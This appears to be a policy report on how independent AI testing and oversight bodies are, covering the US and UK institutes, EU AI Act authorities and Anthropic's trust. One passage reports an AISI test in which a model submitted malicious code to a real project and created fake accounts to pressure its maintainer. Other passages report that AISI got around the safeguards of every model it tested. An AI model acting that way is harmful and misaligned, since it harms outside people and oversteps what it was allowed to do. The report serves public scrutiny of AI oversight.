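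One reply is that Moonshot had released Kimi K3 openly, so attackers could run the same tests themselves. That would explain the report on Kimi but not the silence on propaganda. The evidence for that silence comes from press reports, and the centre may have had other priorities.

Members of both parties objected. The first was Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, in a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published evaluations help American researchers and warn businesses off insecure Chinese models, and asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and only sent a copy to Lutnick, whose department runs the centre, so he evidently thought the decision lay with the White House.

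In August, Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick asking him to give, by 1 September, the "specific justifications" for the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted web pages and the blocked reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Lutnick did not have to answer a letter from one member, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

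ABC News reports that OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Backing from a company whose models it tests is awkward for the centre, but it is hard to criticise OpenAI for requesting more testing capacity.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports, citing a Commerce official, that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. The request that staff report informally to a White House office became public in November.

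The arrangement gives the president no new legal power, because he could already direct the centre through the commerce secretary, but it removes some of the distance between him and the centre's testers. A NIST scientist used to send a finding up through a laboratory director and a cabinet secretary, either of whom might have defended it. A tester who deals with the president's advisers every week will quickly learn what they want to hear and may start to adjust findings to suit them, as the EU Court of Justice feared when it wrote of prior compliance. An informal arrangement also leaves less to inspect, and there may be no written terms for Congress to request.

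The hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre prominence and money deserves some weight, because the centre is small, has no permanent head and so has little to lose. A warning about a dangerous model is also more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. But these benefits had not appeared by November, when the budget had not grown and the director's post was still empty.

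Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has called for a law that would make the centre a permanent unit of NIST. Such a law could also give it its own budget line and a duty to publish. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, it is doubtful that the law could protect the director from dismissal.

### Britain's institute moves to the centre of government

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) started in November 2023 and was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced on 22 July that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. According to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026), a minister specified in a September letter that AISI's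 host is the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT, on the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

The move has one advantage for independence. The business department took over AI growth, investment and infrastructure, so the ministers who try to attract AI companies no longer run the body that tests those companies' models. But the separation is incomplete, because the prime minister's office also houses a new AI Taskforce, whose job includes unlocking AI's "opportunities" for growth, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works for both the prime minister's office and the business department.

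AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says that her advice covered national security and economic growth, and Narayan thanked her for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres. She therefore ran AISI's technical work while helping the government to attract the industry. There is no sign that this changed a test result, and a technical chief with direct access to the prime minister is well placed to get a warning heard. But the EU Court of Justice found the link between Austria's privacy regulator and the head of government's department unlawful without any proof of harm, and Leung's link to the prime minister was closer than that.

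Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September, for personal reasons. The government had not concluded that the jobs conflicted, and it gave her a similar but smaller pair of roles, as vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

British ministers have also been relaxed about ties to industry. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA does not test models, so the case is not direct evidence about AISI, but it does suggest how the government might handle a similar conflict there. Parliament worried early on about AISI's reliance on the industry.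 In 2024 a House of Lords committee recommended stronger safeguards in DSIT against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

### The statute that has not arrived

The government once planned to give AISI a basis in law. According to a 2025 briefing by the campaign group ControlAI, ministers promised this in their response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. ControlAI wants AISI to become a regulator, so it has a reason to interpret the promise broadly. A statutory body can be purely advisory, so a law might have secured AISI's existence without giving it any power over companies.

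It got neither. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November 2026 that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models), and that AISI's work had depended on voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent.

In the July reorganisation, Burnham could move AISI from one department to another by announcement because the institute has no founding statute. With one, Parliament could have decided in advance who hosts AISI, how the government chooses its head and which results it must publish. A prime minister who wanted something different would then have had to change the law in public.

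### Seventeen days without new models

AISI has no legal right to see any model. In 2024 a Commons committee found that some developers had not given AISI access for pre-release testing, which was meant to be the focus of its work. At the previous year's AI summit, companies had agreed to provide this access. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused.

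The most serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

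The White House then reversed its decision. The Straits Times reported this on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days.

The United States had a respectable reason for its request, because a government will want to check its own networks first if a model can find holes in software faster than people can fix them. Seventeen days is not long, but if a company launches a model in that time, AISI loses its only chance to test it before release. The larger problem is that AISI's access depends on the companies and the White House, and it has little influence over either. A British law requiring access would have given the companies a reason to refuse the American request, but it might also have led them to keep the models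 out of Britain.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to lead research on subjects such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions, and to help British firms that test and certify AI, a market the government thinks could be worth nearly 20 billion pounds a year by 2030. AISI would then worry less about losing a developer's favour. But promoting these firms would give it a new group of clients, and it might be slow to point out that one of them does poor work.

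### What has each institute published that hurt?

The best visible sign that a testing body is independent in practice is that it sometimes publishes something its government or an important company would have preferred to keep quiet. Outsiders cannot see most of the pressure on the body, or the findings it decides to leave out. The sign is imperfect, because a body may publish nothing embarrassing simply because it found nothing wrong.

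AISI does well on independence from companies. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it said it had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, and that protection varied between companies, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. Because the first finding covers every system, it embarrasses the industry more than any one firm. The report also said that safeguards were improving.

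A stronger example is AISI's account, published in October 2026, of a test that had gone wrong in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. AISI had left the internet connection on and turned off the model's cyber safeguards to measure its full abilities. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* notes that this limits what the result means for ordinary customers. Publishing the account embarrassed both AISI and a company whose cooperation AISI needs. Silence would have been risky, since the maintainer might have told the story first, but AISI published much more than it had to, including the finding that the model did not attack less when told its target was a real, unrelated person.

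AISI's findings do not always change what companies do. In June 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch. The peer said that some of these might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

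AISI reports that embarrassed the British government are harder to find. The institute tests companies' models, so it has had few opportunities to produce one. The reorganisation may create an opportunity, because the Cabinet Office is now responsible for both AISI and the use of AI across the civil service. If AISI found that a model used by officials was unsafe, the prime minister's office would have to let it criticise the prime minister's own programme. Downing Street published a letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026) on 30 November, but this is weak evidence of the institute's independence, since a prime minister can choose which letters to release.

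The American record is weaker. In November 2024, under Biden, the US institute and AISI published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which the American testers got round most of the safeguards they tried. The evaluations that Budd and Khanna cite from the Trump years are all of Chinese models. Those reports may be accurate, but Washington welcomed findings that a Chinese rival was insecure, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from them about whether the centre could publish unwelcome ones. The order to stop publishing suggests that it could not.

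### The eight points of control

| Point of control | United States: CAISSI | Britain: AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Commerce Department chooses the head; the White House reportedly forced out its first choice in 2026 | The government chooses, with no procedure in statute |
| Removal | No protection; one director left after four days | No protection in statute |
| Instructions | The White House can give them and has done so | Ministers can give them; no comparable order has come to light |
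| Money | 10 million dollars a year | About eight times as much, also from the government |
| Staffing | Departures; a plan to move three senior officials to the White House | Skilled recruits despite lower pay than in industry; its technology chief also advised the prime minister until September 2026 |
| Access to information | Voluntary agreements with companies | Goodwill; interrupted for 17 days at the White House's request |
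| Publication | Mostly halted since June 2026 | Continues, with no legal duty or right to publish |
| Reorganisation | Renamed twice without a new law | Moved to the prime minister's office without a new law |

The legal positions of the British and American institutes are nearly the same. AISI, like some of the European regulators that Maggetti studied, looks more independent in practice than its legal position would suggest. But it is young, and the American centre also looked fairly independent until the administration took an interest in what it published.

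### Institutes in six other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI, often set up with British help. The table shows the arrangements six governments made in 2024 and 2025, along with South Korea's later law. Some details may have changed since. The table lists the organisation in charge where no law specifies who appoints the head.

| Country | Legal basis | Host | Who appoints the head | Power to demand models |
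|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | The host agency | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | The host laboratory | None of its own; the science ministry can demand documents |
| Canada | Government decision | The federal innovation department | The department | None |
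| Singapore | Government designation | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | The university | None |
| India | Government programme | The electronics and IT ministry, working with universities | The ministry | None |
| France | Government decision; no legal personality of its own | A network of existing bodies, steered by the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | No single head at launch | None; the EU AI Office has powers over general-purpose models |

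South Korea's institute is the only one of the six with a basis in statute, and the statute lets the science minister run it. The statute therefore makes the institute harder to abolish but no more independent of the minister. Singapore's testers may be slightly more independent of ministers because a university employs them, although the government pays for the work.

### A separate British regulator

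Several British bodies have concluded that testing without powers is not enough. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

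In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made recommendations on ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain models, to have a company's safety claims independently checked, and to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee pointed out that AISI "is not a regulator" and that nothing guarantees action if AISI and the company assess a model differently.

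Parliament could give the new powers to AISI itself, as ControlAI proposed. AISI already has people who understand the models, and Britain might struggle to recruit a second group. But companies show AISI unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. If it could, they would probably send only what the law required, through their lawyers, and the informal conversations would stop. ControlAI also wanted its "independent" regulator to sit under DSIT, which would have left ministers with most of the points of control.

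A separate regulator could order a company to provide a model, pass it to AISI for testing, and decide what to do about the result. This seems the better arrangement, but protecting the regulator alone would not be enough. If AISI stayed in the prime minister's office, a minister who did not want a model stopped would find it easier to have AISI test something else that month, or delay its report until after the launch, than to pressure the regulator. Any law that protects the regulator's decisions therefore also has to protect AISI's choice of tests and the timing of its reports.

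The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so a formal reply is due in January 2027. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has already answered in part by rejecting compulsory independent testing, which he worried would lead developers to withhold their models. They would have at least as much reason to do so if a British regulator could also order a model off the market.

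## How independent are the authorities that enforce the EU AI Act?

EU authorities already have many of the powers that British parliamentary committees want for Britain. They can demand documents, fine companies and order AI products off the market. But the AI Act protects the independence of some authorities much better than others. It gives the least protection to the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models from inside the European Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry.

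### Who enforces what

National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act for most AI products, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and made the Office the only enforcer for many products built on those models. The new powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

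The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, covers products whose developer, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The AI Office would supervise Google if it used its Gemini model to build a tool for screening job applicants, but a Spanish authority would supervise a Spanish start-up that built a similar tool on Gemini. In both cases, a national authority would supervise an unrelated employer using the tool.

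The table combines these rules with those on the European Commission's *Article 74* page. "High-risk" is the Act's term for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

| What the authority supervises | Who enforces the Act | Independence required |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models; most products that a model's developer builds on it; AI in very large online platforms and search engines | The Commission, through the AI Office | The Commission's own treaty duty |
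| High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Normally the existing regulator for that product | Article 70 |
| High-risk AI used directly in financial services | Normally the financial supervisor | Article 70 |
| High-risk AI for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | A data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions | Complete independence |
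| Other high-risk AI, such as hiring tools | An authority that each country chooses | Article 70 |
| AI used by EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor | Complete independence, under separate EU rules |

The national part of this system is largely untested. Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but some were late. The Omnibus postpones the main duties on high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, citing these delays and missing technical standards. A government can therefore hold back oversight by being slow to set up an authority, even if it never gives that authority instructions.

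### The wording of Article 70

National authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", according to the European Commission's *Article 70* page. Their members must also avoid any action incompatible with their duties. The 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

The GDPR requires "complete independence" and spells out what that involves. Article 70 of the AI Act contains no ban on instructions, no minimum term, no limit on dismissal, and no right to a separate budget or to choose staff. The matching passage in the Act's preamble, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 154*, mentions none of these either.

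Article 70 has stricter rules on resources. Countries must give their authorities enough money, equipment and permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, and must report to the Commission every two years on whether the money and staff are adequate. An authority could cite these duties in a budget dispute, although Article 70 gives it no way to enforce them.

Members of the Act's scientific panel, who only advise the AI Office and national authorities, may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*. Most of the authorities that impose fines lack this explicit protection.

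Article 74(8) sets a stricter standard for high-risk AI used in law enforcement, border control, justice and elections. Countries must assign oversight of these systems to either a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions under the EU's data protection directive for the police. Those conditions include complete independence, a ban on taking instructions and terms of at least four years for members. The stricter standard makes sense because the government uses many of these systems, and so has an interest in how they are supervised.

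The 2026 amendments may have opened a gap in this protection. They exclude systems "provided by" law enforcement and border authorities from the AI Office's new powers. Read literally, that exclusion does not cover a system that a developer builds on its own model and sells to the police. The AI Office would then supervise the developer, and the independent national authority would supervise only the police force that used the system. The legislators may not have intended this, since the preamble refers to leaving sectors with specific supervision to national authorities.

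### Strict and loose readings

If the EU Court of Justice read Article 70 as strictly as it read the data protection rules, even the risk of political influence would break the law. A minister could not overrule an authority, assess its managers for promotion or demand information about all its work. A company facing a fine could argue that the authority had no right to impose it. Many countries would have to reorganise, because units inside ministries often carry out product checks.

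On a loose reading, Article 70 would protect only the handling of individual cases. A minister could not order officials to clear a particular company's product, but could still choose the authority's head, set its priorities, cut its budget and dismiss its managers. This would do little to prevent prior compliance, in which officials decide cases the way they think the minister wants.

The text supports the loose reading. The phrase comes from product safety law, where a 2008 EU regulation used almost the same words for authorities that were often part of a ministry. The legislators could also have banned instructions in Article 70, as they did in Article 68. And if Article 70 already required the independence of a privacy regulator, Article 74(8) would be largely redundant.

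The strict reading better fits the purpose of the independence requirement, because governments buy AI and compete for AI investment, so their interest in it extends well beyond policing. In the Polish rail case, the Court gave weight to a similar conflict of interest even though the law did not expressly require independence from ministers. It might therefore adopt a compromise, allowing a ministry to host an authority unless its minister has a stake in the products under review. This would be sensible but hard to apply, because most economic ministers now have some stake in AI.

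### What governments have chosen

Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), took effect on 29 July. It gives the central role in enforcement to the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, which is also supposed to promote innovation in AI (Schäfer, *Bundesnetzagentur*). The regulator answers to a ministry. In 2021 the EU Court strengthened the regulator's independence in energy matters, but that ruling was based on energy law and does not extend to AI.

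For the sensitive uses in Article 74(8), the German bill proposed an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur. A submission from Hamburg on the draft described the overall structure as a promising way to keep administration simple and efficient. Sombetzki (2026) was more critical in a statement to the Bundestag. The chamber would consist of the regulator's president, as chair, and the regulator's two vice-presidents. The bill declared the chamber completely independent and barred it from taking instructions, but left open how this would work in practice.

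Sombetzki's objection is sound because the chamber's members could refuse an instruction about facial recognition but would still run the Bundesnetzagentur, whose other work a ministry supervises. The EU Court objected to a similar link between Austria's privacy regulator and a government department. Members would be much better protected from ministerial influence if the Bundestag elected them for a fixed term and they held no other job at the agency.

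A lack of funding could also limit the German authority. The bill before the Bundestag put the direct staff cost of the Bundesnetzagentur's new specialist tasks at about 3.7 million euros a year, a modest sum for Europe's largest economy.

Some German observers read Article 70 strictly. The foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024) considered which existing agency should enforce the Act and concluded that the competition authority and the federal cybersecurity office were not independent enough. Few of the regulators that governments have chosen would easily meet that standard.

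Italy chose two government agencies as its AI Act authorities in Law 132 of September 2025. The cybersecurity agency, ACN, inspects AI systems and imposes penalties, while the digital agency, AgID, approves certifiers. Financial supervisors remain responsible for their own sector. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss ACN's director, and AgID works under the direction of the prime minister or a delegated minister. Both agencies must also promote AI.

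The European Commission objected to the draft Italian law in November 2024, reminding Italy that authorities supervising AI in policing, border control, justice and elections must be as independent as data protection authorities. Italy's parliament kept both agencies anyway, while leaving the privacy regulator's existing powers intact. The Commission's objection relied on the stricter standard for sensitive uses, so it gives little support to the idea that Article 70 alone forbids an agency under the prime minister.

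Hajduk's *Unfinished Architecture* uses a June 2025 draft to analyse Poland's plan for a new commission. The commission would have the strongest formal protection among the four countries. The lower house of parliament would appoint the chair for five years with the upper house's consent, and the chair could be dismissed only for cause. The chair would appoint two deputies after an open competition. The other four members would come from the competition, financial, telecoms and broadcasting regulators.

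Those four would hold a majority of the seven votes. Hajduk points out that their home regulators may use AI systems that the commission has to supervise, and may resist interpretations that burden the industries they regulate. The draft's rules on conflicts of interest mostly cover individual cases, so they would do little about this. But the members would bring knowledge of four industries, and a minister would have to influence several institutions to control the result.

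The draft let the Polish data protection authority attend meetings but not vote. It also let the new commission issue interpretations of the AI Act that would bind other public authorities. If the commission used one to direct how the data protection authority decides a privacy case, that could break the GDPR's ban on outside influence. The draft also made the digital affairs minister responsible for approving the bodies that certify AI products. Article 70 requires that role to be independent too, and on a strict reading a minister probably would not qualify.

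An earlier version of the Polish draft funded the commission from the fines it imposed, which would have given it a reason to prefer fines to other remedies. The later version sent the money to the state budget. This probably helped by removing that incentive, but it left the commission more dependent on the government for funding.

In Ireland, the office that coordinates enforcement was part of the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment when parliament's AI committee discussed it in October 2025. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the committee that the office should be an independent body with its own budget and commissioner, according to the Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent* (2025). In February 2026, the government published an outline bill to turn the office into a separate statutory body. That would make the office more independent only if the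 statute also limited the department's control over its budget, appointments and choice of cases. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, which the Act empowers to obtain documents about high-risk AI, asked the same committee for protected funding over several years.

Ireland's choice matters to the rest of the EU because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Under the GDPR, a board of national regulators can overrule a single authority in a dispute. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) warns that the Act's equivalent, the European AI Board, has no such power. The 2026 amendments reduced this problem by moving oversight of many of the largest companies' products to the AI Office, so the AI Office's independence now matters more and that of the Irish authorities less.

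### The AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats a reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Novelli and colleagues explain that it belongs to the Commission's department for digital policy, whose management plan guides the Office's priorities and resources. The original text on the European Commission's *Article 64* page did not guarantee the Office money or staff. The Omnibus added a right to "adequate resources", but set no figure and made the right subject to the usual budget procedure.

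The EU treaties require the Commission to be "completely independent" and forbid its members to take instructions from any government. This protects the AI Office well against national politicians. In 2019, the Commission blocked a merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom even though Germany and France both wanted it.

But the treaty duty does not protect the Office's staff from the commissioners who run the Commission, and those commissioners have other aims. When the Commission created the Office, it assigned it to enforce the Act and also to support the rapid deployment of trustworthy AI and the EU's competitiveness. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements. In September 2025, according to press reports, it delayed a fine on Google after its trade commissioner raised concerns during a dispute with the United States. It announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. The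 delay did little harm, but it shows how a trade dispute can affect the timing of a decision about one company.

This arrangement has a reasonable defence. The Commission has enforced competition law for decades while also pursuing industrial policy, and the Court of Justice can review its decisions. The Commission also carries more weight than a small agency would against a company worth trillions of dollars.

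The Omnibus adds some useful checks on the Office's supervision of AI products. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must reply within four months, giving reasons if it declines. It must publish its findings of non-compliance and any binding promises it accepts from a company. Fines go to the EU's general budget, so the Office does not profit from them. But the Office does not have to publish its reasons for refusing to open a case, and a political favour would be hardest to detect in such a refusal.

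In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality, but the final Act did not include it. Novelli and colleagues see advantages in a separate agency like the European Medicines Agency, with a defined mission and more freedom from the Commission's political agenda. They also say an agency could become isolated, define its task narrowly to reduce its workload, or drift away from what elected institutions want. There is also a legal obstacle, because since a 1958 ruling the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the EU can give its agencies.

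One possible compromise is to copy the EU's food safety system, in which the European Food Safety Authority assesses a substance and publishes its opinion, and the Commission and national governments decide whether to allow it. A similar AI agency could test models and publish the results, while the Commission would still decide on fines and recalls. The Commission could choose not to act on a dangerous model, but the test results would be public. The 2026 amendments instead gave the AI Office more power and left it inside the Commission.

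### Scientific panel and private certifiers

The Commission has appointed 60 experts to the scientific panel for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, advise on how to test them and help national authorities. The panel could act as a check on the Office, which would find it harder to claim ignorance of a risk after an alert. But the Commission selects the members, and their terms are half the minimum for a data protection supervisor, so experts who hope for another term have some reason not to embarrass the Commission.

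Article 68 requires each expert to be independent of "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models and to publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) warned the Commission that managing conflicts would not work and urged it to eliminate them. It argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly.

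ICCL also noted that in March 2024 a drug company won a case before the Court of Justice because the expert advice behind a decision was not objectively impartial. An AI developer could challenge a decision on the same grounds if an expert who advised on it had ties to one of the developer's rivals. Strict conflict-of-interest rules therefore protect the AI Office's decisions as well as the public.

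It is hard to decide what counts as a tie. Article 68 does not mention past jobs, research grants or free computing time. Read literally, it is also very broad, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public bodies that release a model free of charge. A professor at a university that had published its own model might be ineligible. Outside specialists in frontier models are scarce, so ICCL's view that the Commission would easily find enough unconflicted academics seems optimistic for that field. A workable rule would exclude anyone who is currently paid by a developer or owns shares in one, and would keep people with older or smaller ties to a developer away from that developer's cases.

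ICCL wanted experts with conflicts of interest to serve only on the Act's advisory forum, if at all, because the forum represents industry and civil society. Novelli and colleagues instead suggest merging the forum with the scientific panel to avoid duplication, even though they describe the forum as essentially institutionalised lobbying. A merger might save some effort, but it would make scientific warnings harder to distinguish from commercial interests.

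Companies may have more influence over notified bodies, the private certifiers that check certain high-risk systems before sale. A company normally chooses and pays its certifier, and Novelli and colleagues report concerns that this makes certifiers less neutral. For products under the AI Office, the Omnibus has the Commission assign the work and lets it withdraw a certifier's authority immediately if the work is poor. This is a clear improvement because the company no longer chooses its certifier, though it still pays the certifier directly.

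### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. Article 26 of the convention requires each party to have an effective way of overseeing compliance, and to ensure that whoever does this works "independently and impartially" and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources.

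This wording is closer to Article 70 than to the GDPR. It does not ban instructions or protect anyone from dismissal. An EU country that satisfied even a loose reading of Article 70 would probably satisfy this wording too. It could matter more in Britain and the United States, whose AI institutes have no statutory independence. But a government could meet the requirement through other bodies, such as a human rights commission, without changing its AI institute.

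The convention's effect on AI developers may also be small. Its obligations apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply these obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It binds only those that ratify it, so a signature alone does not oblige a government to give any oversight body more independence.

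## Can a board inside an AI company act against the company's interest?

A company's board can stop a model faster than any EU, UK or US authority, because directors can review internal test results, refuse to approve a release and dismiss the chief executive in one afternoon. But directors are usually chosen by owners who want the model released. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each set up an unusual body that depends less on the company's owners.

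### What directors owe, and to whom

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and can vote them out. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. They owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to inform themselves properly before deciding (care) and to put the company's interests before their own (loyalty).

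Directors' legal duties leave them room for caution. Courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed business decision, so directors can justify holding back a dangerous model on the ground that a disaster would ruin the company. They would find it harder to justify giving up profit when the harm would fall entirely on other people.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a type of Delaware company with wider duties than an ordinary corporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

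Whether a company is a public benefit corporation matters most when somebody offers to buy it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk offered far more than advisers thought Twitter was worth, so its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

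The wider duty is difficult to enforce. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how a board balances profit against public benefit, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic also has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Public benefit status therefore allows a board to put safety before profit but seldom forces it to.

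### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five outsiders who choose most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its managers and investors and says they hold no equity in the company. The ban on holding equity covers shares that a trustee owns directly.

The trust owns one special share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The company's seven co-founders jointly own another, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that this vote covers the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats whatever the public shareholders want, but they cannot use it to choose the trust's four.

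The founders can keep this vote even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares. If most of them cannot agree on how to use it, the vote follows the split among public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The founders' vote ends once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

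A four-to-three majority is narrow. One of the directors chosen by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reviewed the charter then in force. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and under that charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust had filled another of its seats only in April, so it seems to have had a working majority for about a month. Losing it took only a resignation and a delay in filling the seat, with no rule change or dismissal.

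The trust had been slow before. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the trust had not replaced two trustees who had left months earlier, or filled a board seat it was entitled to fill. Of the five original trustees from 2023, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee in October 2026.

### Who picks the trustees, and who can overrule them

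Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Founders and investors have no vote. However, the trustees must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Stock exchange rules would normally require such a committee to be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The trust was meant to make the board more independent of managers, but this exemption has allowed a manager onto the committee.

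Letting members choose their own successors protects a body well against outsiders, but it offers no remedy if the members become complacent or too friendly with the company. A one-year term is also much shorter than the four-year minimum the GDPR sets for privacy regulators. The short term is less of a risk here because fellow trustees, not the company, decide on renewal.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Paul Christiano, an original trustee and a leading AI safety researcher, left in 2024. The trustees mainly pick directors, which does not require reading test results. But they also have to recognise when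 their directors are making a serious technical mistake, which would require advice from someone outside the company's management.

The trust's power to stop company actions is mostly indirect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a trust that can block important decisions. The charter that loops examined gave it a weaker right, to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the October filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to vote against it, or replace them with people who would. That could work within days if the trustees knew about the danger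 early enough.

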